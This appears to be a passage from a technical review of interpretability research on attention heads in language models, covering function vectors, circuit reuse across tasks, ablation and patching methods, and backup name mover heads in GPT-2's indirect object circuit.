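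Wang and colleagues tested each link in this chain by intervening and measuring the effect, but they did not fully check some of the functions they claimed. For example, they did not examine whether the duplicate-token heads' weights copy positions. They also first searched the intact model, and found the backup name movers only when they repeated the search after ablating the name movers.

### Function vectors

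In a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the task context is a relation that is not given by any single token. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for heads that carry such relations. Their clean prompts contained correct examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. To make the corrupted prompts, they shuffled the outputs among the examples, which removed the relation.

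They did not copy a head's output from a single clean prompt. They averaged its output at the final token over many clean prompts for the same task $t$, which should leave mainly what those prompts have in common. Call this average $\bar a_h^{\,t}$. They then put it into a run on a scrambled prompt $\tilde p$ and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_h = P\left(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h^{\,t}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

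Averaging the causal indirect effect over prompts and tasks gives each head a single score. Patching tests sufficiency here because it puts a head's clean activation into a corrupted run.

GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores. Most were in the early-middle layers, and from the final token they attended mainly to the outputs of the worked examples. One weakness of the score is that it uses probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The ranking may therefore favour heads that matter for tasks where the answer is already fairly likely under the scrambled prompt.

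The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues tested $v_t$ by adding it to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the model. They tried it on prompts with scrambled examples and on prompts that contained only the query word. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, counting only queries that the model gets right when it sees ten correct examples.

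| Model | Scrambled examples | Scrambled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The prompts without examples are the harder test, because only the vector indicates the task. Selecting heads clearly helped, since accuracy on these prompts reached only 9.5% when Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer.

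The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "The word 'daily' means", GPT-J normally continues with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it continued with "tous les jours". The antonym vector raised the success rate in five sentence templates from below 3% to between 46% and 68%.

A function vector does not seem to work by raising the logits of the right answers directly. Adding it in the late layers had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that later components have to process it. Todd and colleagues projected the vectors onto the vocabulary. The vector for plurals decoded to plural nouns, but the one for French decoded to nonsense. They also built new vectors that matched the 100 top-scoring tokens of the originals. For antonyms, accuracy without examples was 48.2% with the original vector and 4.8% with the new one. A ranking by direct effect on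 the logits could easily miss the heads that produce these vectors.

Some vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for another task. For the task of giving the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". With the resulting vector and no examples, the model reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when given ten examples. The method does not work for every task; for translating the last word into French, it gave 6% accuracy, compared with 45% with ten examples.

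These experiments show that the selected heads' outputs can make a model perform a task. Ablation tests whether the model needs these heads when it has proper examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports from ablations in 12 models that learning from a few examples depends mainly on these heads.

### What function vectors carry besides the task

Later work has narrowed the claim that a function vector represents the relation itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, repeated the head search in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to vectors from multiple-choice prompts.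 In the larger Llama model, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they compared its outputs on all pairs of the 1,050 prompts and calculated how well the similarity of two outputs tracked whether the prompts shared a relation. The top five heads on this measure included none of the top five found by patching in any of the four models, and the top-20 lists shared at most four heads. The researchers found the same function-vector heads when they inserted activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, so the difference was not just a consequence of patching within one format.

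The practical difference shows in one of their prompts, which mixed antonym and English-to-French examples and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding the antonym function vector taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector taken from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one taken from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised that of an opening bracket. Vectors made by summing the outputs of the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. But those vectors generally had smaller effects when the formats matched, and very little effect in prompts without examples.

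Activation patching finds the heads whose outputs most affect the answer, and those outputs include information about how to phrase it. A head that represents the relation more abstractly can therefore rank low. But *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which scores heads by a similar measure, cautions that a high score does not prove that the model uses the head or that the head is independent of format.

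Changes in wording matter less than changes in format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested task vectors on 12 tasks in six models, with eight templates for each task. Nadaf computed the vectors by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them, rather than by summing head outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for antonyms, plurals and past tenses lost less than ten percentage points of accuracy when Nadaf moved them to a different template, though English-to-Spanish translation lost 17.6. All the templates were short English prompts that called for an open answer, so these results are compatible with what Opiełka and colleagues found. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and vector strengths, so the accuracies are optimistic.

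Nadaf's results agree with the earlier finding that these vectors do not directly encode the answer. Vectors with more than 90% accuracy still projected to incoherent sets of tokens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, a vector could steer the model to correct answers even though projecting the unsteered residual stream onto the vocabulary almost never revealed them at any layer. Some of this gap may come from a difference in how strict the two tests were. For most tasks, a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the projection had to place the correct token among its ten highest.

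### Mover heads in a second task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether different tasks use the same heads in GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. If every task had its own heads, tracing a circuit would explain only that task. The paper first reproduces the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then applies path patching to a task in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

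The colour task and the indirect object task use much of the same circuit. In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list, and mover heads copy a colour to the end of the prompt. Many of these movers, including 15.14 and 16.15, also copy the name in the indirect object task. The circuits differ mainly in what directs the movers' attention. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads direct it away from the repeated name. In the colour task, content-gatherer heads collect the object's name and the word "color" from the question and direct the movers' attention to the right item.

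Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherers by blocking three of them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking three random heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads for each task and found 32 heads in total, 25 of which were in both circuits. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the names circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colours circuit. The researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, and a different cut-off would presumably give a different figure.

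An intervention by Merullo and colleagues gives a stronger argument for reuse. On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours but was right only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the circuit would work more like the one for the indirect object task, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The mover heads responded as their role in the indirect object task predicted, which would be a surprising coincidence if the two circuits only happened to contain the same heads.

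### Heads that behave alike on both prompts

Patching can only detect a head whose output differs between the two prompts. If the outputs are identical, replacing one with the other does nothing in either direction, even if the model's performance depends on the head. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country someone leads. Patching will find components that respond to the person but miss those that indicate the answer should be a country.

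The role-swapped prompts above first differ at the second "John". Heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so every activation before that word is identical in both runs. The previous-token heads act at "went", right after the first "John", so they would score zero on this pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues could find them because their altered prompts changed all the names.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, distinguish context-sensitive heads from task-critical ones. A context-sensitive head shows its characteristic activation pattern only when tokens are arranged in a particular way, as an induction head does with a repeated sequence. A task-critical head is one the model needs for the task. Previous-token heads can be task-critical without being context-sensitive, because they attend one position back in any text. A context-sensitive head may also react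 to the changed word without affecting the answer, in which case it isn't task-critical. When a previous-token head attends to the same place in both prompts, its output still differs if the word there has changed, and patching can then detect it.

Andersen and colleagues needed the distinction to speed up path patching, which takes several runs for every connection. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, first discards heads with a cheap pruning score and then applies path patching to the rest. An existing score, based on weights and on activations for clean prompts, tended to drop context-sensitive heads. They therefore added a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between clean and corrupted activations:

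$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

The contrastive score has the opposite fault, because a head that behaves similarly on both prompts scores close to zero. Keeping every head that either score selects helps with both problems. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, ordinary path patching had found 21 heads. The original score selected 17 of them, the contrastive score 16, and the two together 19.

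Across five tasks and four models, the method needed about 2.5 to 15 times less computation than path patching alone, but the circuits it found were somewhat worse. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it found 19 heads, 18 of which were among the original 21, but running the model on just those heads restored 82% of the logit difference instead of 97%. In GPT-2 Large, it found fewer than half of the 193 heads path patching selected and restored 68% instead of 93%.

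Path patching is a less fixed standard than this comparison implies. Andersen and colleagues ran an automated version, which includes a head if its effect is far enough above the average. Depending on the thresholds, the circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small had from 13 heads, which restored 27% of the logit difference, to 115 heads, which restored 114%. A circuit can exceed 100% if it leaves out heads that reduce the difference. On another task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the contrastive score alone produced a better-performing circuit than path patching did, although it lacked more than a quarter of the heads in the path patching circuit.

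A researcher who suspects that patching has missed a head can change more of the corrupted prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with the names. The researcher can also use zero ablation, which removes a head's output even if that output would be the same on both prompts.

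## Removing one head or one class of heads

Activation patching can show that a head's output is enough to make a model do a task. Researchers remove the head to test whether the model needs it on an ordinary prompt. They have removed single heads, classes of heads and entire circuits, and the result often depends on what they left in place.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

A model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt could rely on induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It could also rely on function-vector heads, whose outputs carry the relation the examples share. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed each class from 12 models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

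Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens, and for function vectors by activation patching on 26 tasks. They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, highest scores first, by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. As a control, they removed random heads. They tested the models on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

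The two classes are hard to separate cleanly. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Fewer heads were in the top 2% on both scores. Seven of the models had none, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Removing a large number of induction heads therefore also removes heads that carry function vectors.

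Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without accounting for this overlap. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy most, followed by induction heads and then random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two classes mattered about equally.

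The comparison probably favours function-vector heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, which is close to what the test measures, but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing only partly corrects for this. The function-vector heads were also intact when the induction heads were removed, and may have compensated for them. Induction heads clearly could not compensate for function-vector heads, so the asymmetry is real, but the experiment does not show how much induction heads contribute when both classes are working.

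Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads matter a great deal for in-context learning. Much of their disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt comes from how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in the model's loss (its prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as model size increased.

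A difference between two losses can also grow under ablation even when both losses get worse. Olsson and colleagues saw it grow when they removed most of the other heads, as if the damage had made the model better at using context. In an invented example, an ablation might raise the loss at the 50th token from 4.0 to 4.6 and the loss at the 500th from 3.5 to 3.8, so the difference grows from 0.5 to 0.8. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of the language or the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text can improve the predictions more.

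### Circuits that several tasks share

Removing a set of heads may impair a model on one task simply because it impairs the model on almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

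For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of patching every attention head and MLP block, using gradients instead of a separate run for each component, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept in at least half of its examples. They then set the outputs of these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they zeroed a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

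The circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of the components on an example's list belonged to the task's circuit. Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the control set, by an average of 56% of the original accuracy. To measure whether a circuit is specific to task $A$, Li and Subramani compared the loss from removing its own circuit with the average loss from removing those of the other five tasks:

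$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit. The average gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was 0.7 percentage points, so both did about as much harm. Mean ablation gave a gap of 1.6 points. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons gave a gap of 29.4 points, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the task's circuit.

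It is less clear how much of this applies to attention heads. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and each example's list has 24 places, so the circuits for any two tasks were bound to be nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention heads make up between half and three quarters of each circuit, and the gap was still close to zero. But zeroing these circuits also removed many MLP blocks, which alone may have caused most of the damage.

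For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also separately removed the components shared by both circuits and the components found in only one. This comes closer to testing the heads, because the shared components are mostly MLP blocks, and in the larger circuits most of the heads are among the unshared components. Removing a task's unshared components generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its unshared components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

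They also repeated the main analysis with relevance patching, another way of estimating effects. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one), while the original method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The relevance-patching circuits were somewhat more specific, with a gap of 5.4 points, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 11% of its original value more than removing random components did.

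The circuits of all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B have 17 components in common, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where these heads attend from the final token, using 16 prompts per task:

| Head | Share of attention on the beginning-of-text token | Share on the body of the prompt | Share on the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76.2% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| L9H21 | 42.0% | 38.9% | 13.7% |
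| L15H18 | 14.4% | 73.7% | 2.0% |

L15H18 (layer 15, head 18) looks like a general-purpose carrier of task context. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in the indirect object task. L4H10 is an attention sink, meaning it directs most of its attention to the first token whatever the prompt contains. Finding a sink here is odd because the method only scores components whose output differs between the original and altered prompts. L4H10 may contribute at earlier positions, where the researchers did not record attention.

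They did not remove the three heads individually, so the evidence for L15H18's role is its attention pattern and its membership of all six circuits. They also question whether overlap between circuits means that two tasks share an algorithm, as Merullo and colleagues had argued for names and colours. The model might need the common components for any task. This objection is weaker against the experiment in which Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads and the mover heads responded as predicted.

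Accuracy may also hide some specificity. All five models scored 100% on the indirect object task, so an ablation could have reduced their confidence without changing any answers. Li and Subramani also studied features in Gemma 2 2B, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network identified. Zeroing the 256 features common to most of the indirect object examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by example. A head is a coarser unit than a feature, and the same head can carry a different name in each prompt.

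### One head in three kinds of sequence

The same head can be almost irrelevant to one task and essential to a very similar one. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) gave GPT-2 short prompts that pair names or objects with consecutive numbers. One prompt starts at 2 and ends with "Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in", which the model should continue with "6". Other prompts used the same templates with number words or months.

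Their score is the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item given, as a percentage of the intact model's value. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over prompts in which the numbers or months were in random order. They did this in the full model and in a circuit for each task, made by pruning components until the score fell to about 80%. The table gives the loss in score after removing one head.

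| Head | Numerals, full model | Numerals, circuit | Number words, full model | Number words, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 44.3% | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 27.8% | 38.0% | 18.7% |
| 4.4 | 13.1% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 34.1% |
| 7.11 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 61.5% | 44.8% |
| 9.1 | 8.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% | 27.7% |

Removing head 0.1 from the full model reduced performance by 4.6% for numerals, 91.9% for number words and 29.9% for months. Wang and colleagues identified it as a duplicate-token head, and Lan and colleagues suspect that it responds to the repeated wording in the prompts. That can't explain the differences between the tasks, because all three use the same wording. Removing the first MLP layer also reduced performance least for numerals (62.6%, compared with 96.0% for number words). Perhaps the first layer matters more when the model must map a word to a number, though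 the paper doesn't test this.

For numerals, head 0.1 mattered nearly ten times as much in the circuit as in the full model. If the pruned components only added fixed amounts to the score, removing the head would have lowered the circuit's score by about 5% or 6%. The much larger loss suggests that something in the full model made up for the missing head. Lan and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small has backup routes for numerals, or that some of these heads are backups. This explanation does not extend to number words, where all five heads mattered less in the circuit than in the full model.

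Head 9.1's weights suggest a larger role in counting than ablation shows. Given a numeral, its output-value weights place the next numeral among the top five tokens 87% of the time, but removing the head lowered performance on numerals by only 8.8%. Removing the MLP layer that follows it lowered performance by 71.3%.

Lan and colleagues set heads to zero in Llama 2 7B and tested it on 43 questions that it had previously answered correctly, of the form "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" Removing three heads important for sequences made the model fail on 37.2% of the questions, compared with an average of 12.6% for three random heads. With the important heads removed, it answered the August question with November instead of May.

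The simplest sequences were harder to disrupt. To stop the model from continuing most sequences like "1 2 3", the researchers had to remove about 40 to 80 of its 1,024 heads. They suggest that the large circuits contain many backup circuits. The result also means that if a model can still count after losing any one head, this is little evidence about whether that head normally helps.

### Blocking a route instead of removing a head

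Removing a head removes everything it reads and writes, including information unrelated to the behaviour under study. Keeping the head but stopping it from reading certain tokens is sometimes more informative.

Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared the two approaches in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses between several options. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing what belongs under it. Laya places a marker token in front of each option and computes a score at each marker. Unlike the other models here, Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

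Laya is supposed to choose an option by its description, but it often goes by the name instead. To show this, Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description. They ranked all 448 heads in a fine-tuned version of Laya by how much each favoured the name, and replaced each top head's output with its average over unaltered questions. In a separate experiment, they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in four middle layers. The first results column covers question types they had not used to rank the heads.

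| Intervention | Follows the misplaced name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Remove top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Remove top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Remove top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Block marker-to-name attention, layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Blocking the route had a larger effect than ablating any set of heads tested, and it barely changed accuracy on unaltered questions. Removing ten random heads left the model following the name on 73.6% of questions, so the heads selected by the ranking had some influence. But removing any single head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, and removing the larger sets badly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

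Layer 16 illustrates why the two methods give different results. Blocking only the marker-to-name attention in that layer reduced the rate by 41.2 points, whereas removing all 16 of its heads reduced it by less than five. In the same layer, the markers also attend to the description, which counteracts the information from the name. Removing the heads removes both sources of information, so the effects largely cancel. Khan and colleagues also found that how strongly a head attends to the name did not predict the effect of removing it (rank correlation 0.01).

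Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking attention to the name shifts it to other tokens, and some of it may go to the description. Part of the improvement could come from this extra attention to the description rather than from the loss of the name. The study also covers only one architecture and synthetic questions, so the contrast with head ablation may not hold elsewhere.

Researchers can avoid the shift in attention by removing only the head's output, which leaves its queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets a head's output vector to zero after the attention step and before the output projection. It does this to the top 2% of copying heads in each layer of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, and to the same number of random heads as a control. Heads in later layers still read a changed residual stream, so they may attend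 to different tokens.

Olsson and colleagues ruled out that change as well by freezing the attention patterns. In this pattern-preserving ablation, every head keeps the attention weights it had in the intact run while the chosen head's output is missing. With $A(x)$ for all the original attention weights and $\ell$ for the logit of the right answer, the measured effect is

$$\ell\left(x \mid a_h \leftarrow 0,\; A \leftarrow A(x)\right) - \ell(x)$$

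The method suits attention-only models. Once the attention weights are fixed, such a model is nearly linear, so removing a head roughly subtracts its contribution.

But freezing attention also hides how heads change where later heads attend, which is one of the main ways they influence each other. In the "Professor Okafor" example, removing the previous-token head in the ordinary way leaves the induction head without the record it needs to find "Okafor". With frozen attention, the induction head still attends to "Okafor" and copies it, so the previous-token head seems to contribute little. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object task would also look unimportant, since they work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. Comparing the frozen and ordinary results can therefore show how much of a head's effect comes from changing where other heads attend.

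In models with MLP layers, the effects of heads do not simply add up, even when attention is frozen. Olsson and colleagues note that an MLP mechanism might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one. Removing one head at a time would then miss both heads' contributions.

### Auditing a single-head ablation

Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* follows one such experiment from the code to the conclusion. The model is GPT-2 small, and the main task is to copy a word. Each prompt lists four random common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should give the fourth.

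The audit began with existing code that made the mistake described earlier, zeroing a head's channels after the output projection. Its results were almost uncorrelated with the correct method's ($r = 0.057$), and Huang found the same in DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2 ($r = 0.001$). The faulty code runs without an error and produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher has to check directly that the intervention zeroes only the intended head's values.

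The choice of score can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small copied the right word in 99.5% of the prompts, and accuracy that close to the maximum might not reflect a large loss of confidence. On the comparison task, simple addition problems, its accuracy was 0% and could not fall further. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both cases.

Huang chose the top five heads on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100, to keep chance from deciding which heads looked important. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies a typical probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 nats for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets matched the average drop for the chosen five. Huang removed the heads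 one at a time and did not test removing all five together.

The five heads clearly affect copying, but they may not be specific to it. Huang subtracted the loss on addition from the loss on copying and got 0.139 nats. That implies a loss of about 0.273 nats on addition, roughly two thirds of the loss on copying. The difference was at least as large in about 77 of 1,000 random sets of heads ($p = 0.078$), which is suggestive at best. In a larger run with 500 prompts, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference was only 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). The selected heads in DistilGPT2 passed this test ($p = 0.001$), so the result may depend on the model.

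Four of the five heads are in the first two layers (0.0, 0.7, 0.10 and 1.3), and the fifth is in the final layer (11.0). This is surprising because the copying task is a standard example of what induction heads do. An induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so at least the three heads in layer 0 must be doing something else.

Huang does not explain this. Early heads have an advantage in such a ranking because every later component can read their output, but this cannot be the full explanation, since other heads in the same layers had little effect. The use of zero ablation may matter more. If later layers rely on a constant part of these heads' output, removing it would disrupt many tasks, which fits the damage to addition. Some of the heads may also help with copying. Lan and colleagues include head 0.10 in the indirect object identification circuit, and both copying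 and indirect object identification depend on detecting repeated words.

Alternatively, the induction heads may matter but be able to replace one another. GPT-2 small has several, so removing one at a time would then do little damage, while an early head with no substitute would rank at the top. Mean ablation would show how much of the damage comes from the missing constant, and removing the induction heads together would show whether they compensate for one another.

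## Backup heads in the indirect object circuit

In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small's three name mover heads copy the indirect object, such as "Mary," to the end of the prompt. When researchers remove all three, other heads make up for most of the loss, and the model still prefers "Mary." As Gong and colleagues note, this is the only circuit with a documented list of backup heads, so most claims about backup heads start from it.

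### Discovery and definition

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any heads. Most roles in their circuit belonged to several heads, so there might have been name movers besides the three they knew about (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). They mean-ablated all three together, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell from 3.56 by only about 0.18, or 5%. They then repeated the path patching search from each head to the logits, this time in the ablated model. Heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly now contributed the most to it.

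Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers by taking the heads that raised the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation and excluding any that already had another role in the circuit. They call this choice arbitrary and report that changing it made little difference to the circuit's behavior. The definition depends only on what a head contributes after the ablation, so a head can qualify even if its contribution did not increase, and it need not have looked like a name mover beforehand.

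In the intact model, the eight heads behave quite differently from one another:

| Backup heads | Where they attend from the final token | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mostly "Mary", much as the name movers do | "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" about equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | More to the first "John" | Mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Unclear: the main text says it copies the name, the appendix that it "writes negatively" |

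Of the eight backup heads, only the six in layers 10 and 11 can change their output in response to the ablation. The other two, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so 9.0 and 9.7 produce the same output whether or not the name movers are there. They may have been listed because of contributions they always make. Later MLP layers may also process their output differently after the ablation, and path patching would count this as part of the heads' effect. If 9.7 does help the right answer, it probably lowers the logit of "John" rather than copying the correct name.

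### How much of the loss the backups make up

In 2026, Gong and colleagues again measured how well backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, using zero ablation on four samples of 96 prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. This is about twice the percentage drop that Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because the studies used different ablation methods and prompts.

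They also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers' direct contribution is almost as large as the whole logit difference, so removing them would have left a difference of only about 0.05 if nothing else had changed. The rest of the model instead restored about 2.24. The eight listed backup heads account for 1.11 of this, or about half, and the other 133 heads for 1.17. Wang and colleagues had already seen part of the change in these other heads. After their ablation, one of the two negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other, 10.7, raised it.

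The eight backup heads are already active in the intact model, where together they contribute 0.57, more than a fifth of the original logit difference. Head 10.6 is typical. In the intact model, its direct contribution is only 0.07, but it already puts 29% of its attention on "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, its contribution rises to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stays near 0.01.

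The backups' contribution nearly tripled, but their output vectors grew by only 15% on average. Most of the increase must therefore come from a change in the vectors' direction, which favours "Mary" over "John" more strongly.

### Removing the name movers and the backups together

If the backups make up for missing name movers, removing both groups should do more damage than expected from removing each group separately. Gong and colleagues compared the drop in logit difference from removing heads one at a time with the drop from removing them together.

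| Heads removed | Sum of the losses one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect and the sum were about equal. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would underestimate this group's combined effect by almost half, and would see little sign that the name movers matter more than the backups.

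Even this larger ablation left a logit difference of about 1.27, half the original, and the model still scored 71% on the task. Some of the remaining logit difference must come from heads on neither list, as the table of direct contributions also suggests.

### Freezing the backups

The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 shows that the backups write more strongly towards "Mary" after the ablation, but not that this change preserves the answer. A later component could cancel the extra output, or other heads could have made up the loss if the backups had not changed. Part of the rise could also come from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head often shrinks the final residual stream, which enlarges every remaining contribution after normalisation. Gong and colleagues calculated the contributions with each run's own normalisation, so their figures include this effect.

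They therefore prevented the backups from responding:

1. Run the intact model and store each backup's output at the final token.
2. Remove the name movers and run the model again. The logit difference is 2.29.
3. Remove the name movers again, but replace each backup's output with the stored one. All other components can still respond.

The loss from freezing a set of heads $X$ after removing the name movers $S$ is

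$$L_{\text{freeze}}(X) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } X)$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. For the eight backups, the loss was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four samples of prompts. This brings the logit difference down to about 1.72. (The backups' contribution in the intact model also happens to be 0.57, but the two figures measure different things.)

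This is stronger evidence than the rise in direct effect because the researchers intervened on the response itself and measured what the model lost. Removing the backups would not isolate the response, since it would also remove what they contribute in the intact model. Based on the figures above, removing them after the name movers causes a further drop of 1.02, of which about 0.57 comes from their response and 0.45 from what they already contributed.

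The loss is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution. Some of that increase may come from normalisation. Later heads may also compensate for the frozen backups, so the test could understate the backups' role.

Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some random sets must have mattered about as much as the documented backups. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads whose direct contribution had risen most, the loss was 1.62. Those sets repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7. Freezing that head makes it suppress "Mary" as strongly as it did when the name movers were promoting the name. The test shows that the model uses the backups' response, but not that the documented backups are the most important part of the compensation.

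### Completeness

The backups also make the circuit harder to describe. Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing its performance with the full model's. A circuit that omits the backups can easily pass this check because the name movers remain active.

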